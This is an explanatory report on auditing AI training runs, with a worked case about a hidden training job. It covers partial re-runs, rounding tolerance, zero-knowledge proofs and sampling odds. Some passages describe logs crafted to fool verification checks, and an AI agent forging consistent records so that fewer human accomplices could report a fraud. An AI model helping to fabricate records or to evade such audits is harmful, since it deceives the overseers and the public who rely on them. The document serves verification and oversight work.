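Statistical detectors were nearly useless against fabricated runs, in which the trainer skipped part of the training and filled in the record with figures modelled on genuine ones. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the detectors rated the fabricated one more suspicious at most 56% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. A plausible loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a run took place, and auditors have to check the computation itself.

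### Re-running part of the training

An auditor can take two neighbouring checkpoints, load the first, repeat the training steps that supposedly connect them, and compare the result with the second. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

The idea dates from *Proof-of-Learning*, a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier re-runs part of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) focused on verifying the data itself, which it called proof-of-training-data. A model usually predicts a passage slightly better just after training on it, and one of the paper's tests checks for this effect. If a checkpoint predicts the data it was supposedly just trained on no better than data from later in the run, the trainer's account is doubtful.

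Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers defeated the early schemes by constructing logs that passed the checks but took less computation to produce than honest training. A successful re-run is therefore good but not conclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests that detect code and data designed to fool partial re-runs.

Even an honest re-run may not match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that can vary from one run to the next, and the small differences build up over thousands of steps. Several recent papers deal with this:

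- *DiFR* (2025) is about using models rather than training them. It reports that special software can remove much of the variation if the model, the program and the chip all stay the same.
- *Hawkeye* (2026) considers an auditor who repeats a computation on an ordinary processor, and warns that even a perfectly correct computation may not match bit for bit.
- *TAO* (2025) accepts small differences, with a separate tolerance for each type of operation.
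- *OVIG* (2026) also allows a tolerance when it compares gradients, the adjustments computed at each training step, and bases it on measured variation.

A generous tolerance makes false accusations less likely but lets more tampering through. Nguyen and colleagues measured the error of a re-run as

distance between the re-run's end and the recorded end ÷ distance the re-run moved.

An honest stretch should score close to 0. In the experiments, a stretch that nobody had computed scored 1. The tolerance was set from the verifier's own honest runs, and for one type of network it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One partly invented stretch scored 0.58 and passed because the tolerance in that test was a loose 0.65.

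Researchers re-ran ten randomly chosen 50-step stretches of each training run. If a share *s* of a run is invented, the probability that all ten checks miss it is at most about (1 − *s*)¹⁰, which is 35% when a tenth of the run is invented and 3% when three-tenths is. The measured miss rates were 31–49% and 2–4%. With 29 stretches, the verifier would catch a run that was one-tenth invented 95% of the time. But if somebody tampered with only one stretch, ten checks had a 1.5–12% chance of including it. A few steps of training on undeclared data would be similarly easy to miss.

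The arithmetic also assumes that the trainer commits to all the checkpoints, for example by sending out a Merkle root, before learning which stretches the verifier will check. The end of each stretch must also match the start of the next, and the end of the last stretch must match the finished model. Otherwise the trainer could submit checkpoints from one run and a model from another.

Re-running a small part of a frontier-scale training run is affordable. Suppose a run took a million steps and 7 million accelerator-hours, and the developer kept a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Re-running 29 of the 1,000 stretches between checkpoints would take 2.9% of the original computing, or about 200,000 accelerator-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $400,000. Storage is more of a problem, because a thousand checkpoints of 800 gigabytes each take up 800 terabytes, and the files needed to resume training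 exactly are usually larger.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company that does not want auditors to see its weights or data may be able to use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the information that went into it.

Existing proofs are far too slow for large training runs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviewed the available systems. The best one for fine-tuning takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of training an adapter for a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, a 4,000-step job would take more than eleven days to prove, for a model about a thirtieth the size of the invented company's flagship. These systems also check a simplified version of the arithmetic that doesn't reproduce the chips' actual rounding.

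One proposed design would have the developer commit to the data, the starting weights and the model's structure before training, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. An auditor could pick steps at random and demand a proof for each. This works only if the chips produce identical results every time. In tests on a small model, enforcing this slowed training by 1.6–8.2%. The total extra cost for a $100 million run might be $2–10 million, not counting the proofs.

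The paper estimates that a working demonstration is about 36 months away, in mid-2029. That may be optimistic, because it lists thirteen open problems and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only part of their weights for each word. *OVIG* also describes current proof systems as costly and difficult to deploy at scale.

The most useful idea for a forensic auditor may be to have an outside witness to the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that if every commitment comes from the trainer, the trainer could invent a consistent set for a computation that never happened. They would prefer the witness to be a device owned by the auditor that records traffic between machines. The device would not record traffic between chips inside one server, so it would miss a job run on a single server of eight chips,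 though it would have detected the April job, which ran on 512.

Re-runs and proofs can test only the runs that the company has described, so Baker and colleagues combine re-running with compute accounting. They expect that people could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods also can't be installed retrospectively, so auditors investigating events from before they were installed have to rely on whatever hashes the company's ordinary systems logged.

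### How many records to check

Auditors can't examine every record closely, so they need to know what a random sample would find. If a share *p* of the records are false and the auditors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the records are false, auditors who check 299 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, assuming they recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half of them, they need to check 598 for the same chance.

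If 1% of records are false, 299 random checks are about as likely to include a false one among 40,000 jobs as among 4 million. But if only one job in 40,000 is false, 299 checks have just a 0.75% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditors would have to check 38,000 jobs. The invented company has 600,000 jobs on its list for March to June, so 299 random checks would have a 0.05% chance of including the executives' job.

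A specific tip makes detection far more likely. The employee's details narrowed the list to 140 jobs. If there was an 80% chance that the details were right and the job was among the 140, and a 90% chance that a close look would expose it, then checking all 140 had a 72% chance of finding it. That is about 1,600 times the chance from 299 random checks, for less than half the work.

Random checks are still worth doing, because the employee may not know about everything. They can also show whether the records are generally reliable. If auditors can't find an owner for 30 of 299 ordinary jobs, a suspicious job's missing owner is weaker evidence of tampering.

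### Does AI make consistent forgery cheaper?

AI probably makes some fabricated records harder to detect. Forging a convincing history used to take a lot of work, and the Equity Funding staff who made up insurance files needed plenty of help. An AI system can write months of plausible messages, code reviews and experiment notes in an afternoon. It can also compare a false record with hundreds of genuine ones and correct the contradictions that an auditor would look for. Neat, detailed paperwork is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it was a few years ago.

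AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a fraud, which may matter more than the quality of the forgeries. Tips expose more frauds than any other method, and Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If one executive and an AI agent can do what once took ten employees, fewer people can report it.

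But writing a better document doesn't change a record that somebody else holds. The law firm still has the old root, the cloud provider its invoice, and the power company its meter readings. An AI agent also needs permission to edit each internal system, and its edits may themselves be logged. Auditors can use AI too, for example to check all 600,000 jobs, rather than a few hundred, against storage, network and payroll records. AI seems likely to help forgers most where the company controls every copy, and auditors most where outsiders hold some of the evidence.

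AI may also weaken the cryptography that protects sealed records. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

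One of those standards builds digital signatures from ordinary hash functions, including SHA-256, so hashes are probably safe. Older kinds of signature are a bigger worry, because someone who could forge a timestamping service's signature could backdate a document. Auditors can guard against this by using the newer signatures and leaving copies of each root with several independent people. A backdated version would then pass only if all of them were mistaken or dishonest.

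### Testing the company's training log

The auditors now test the claim that the April job used only customer-service data. Someone has deleted the six checkpoints from the results folder, but the auditors find the first of them in a backup. Its hash matches the hash recorded in the storage system's inventory for the night of 12 April, so the file very probably came from the job.

The auditors can repeat the training from the flagship model to this first checkpoint. It took about 23 hours on 512 chips, so one re-run costs about $23,000 at rental prices. The weights must stay on site, so the auditors choose the machines, install their own copy of the training program, and use the settings from the configuration file they recovered earlier. They do two re-runs with the data in the company's log, then two more that add the undeclared files they found, which contain the employees' private messages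 and the questions about talking to journalists.

| Data used | Error in the first re-run | Error in the second re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Declared customer-service files only | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same files plus the recovered undeclared ones | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Two re-runs with the same data end about 0.09 apart, which lets the auditors estimate the effect of rounding. The company's version is off by far more than 0.09. The other version is much closer, and the remaining gap may be due to the one file in the April folder that nobody has found.

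This is strong evidence that the data list in the company's log is false. When the auditors present it, the company says that an engineer reconstructed the log from memory in November and left out some files by mistake. Re-running the training can't show whether that is true.
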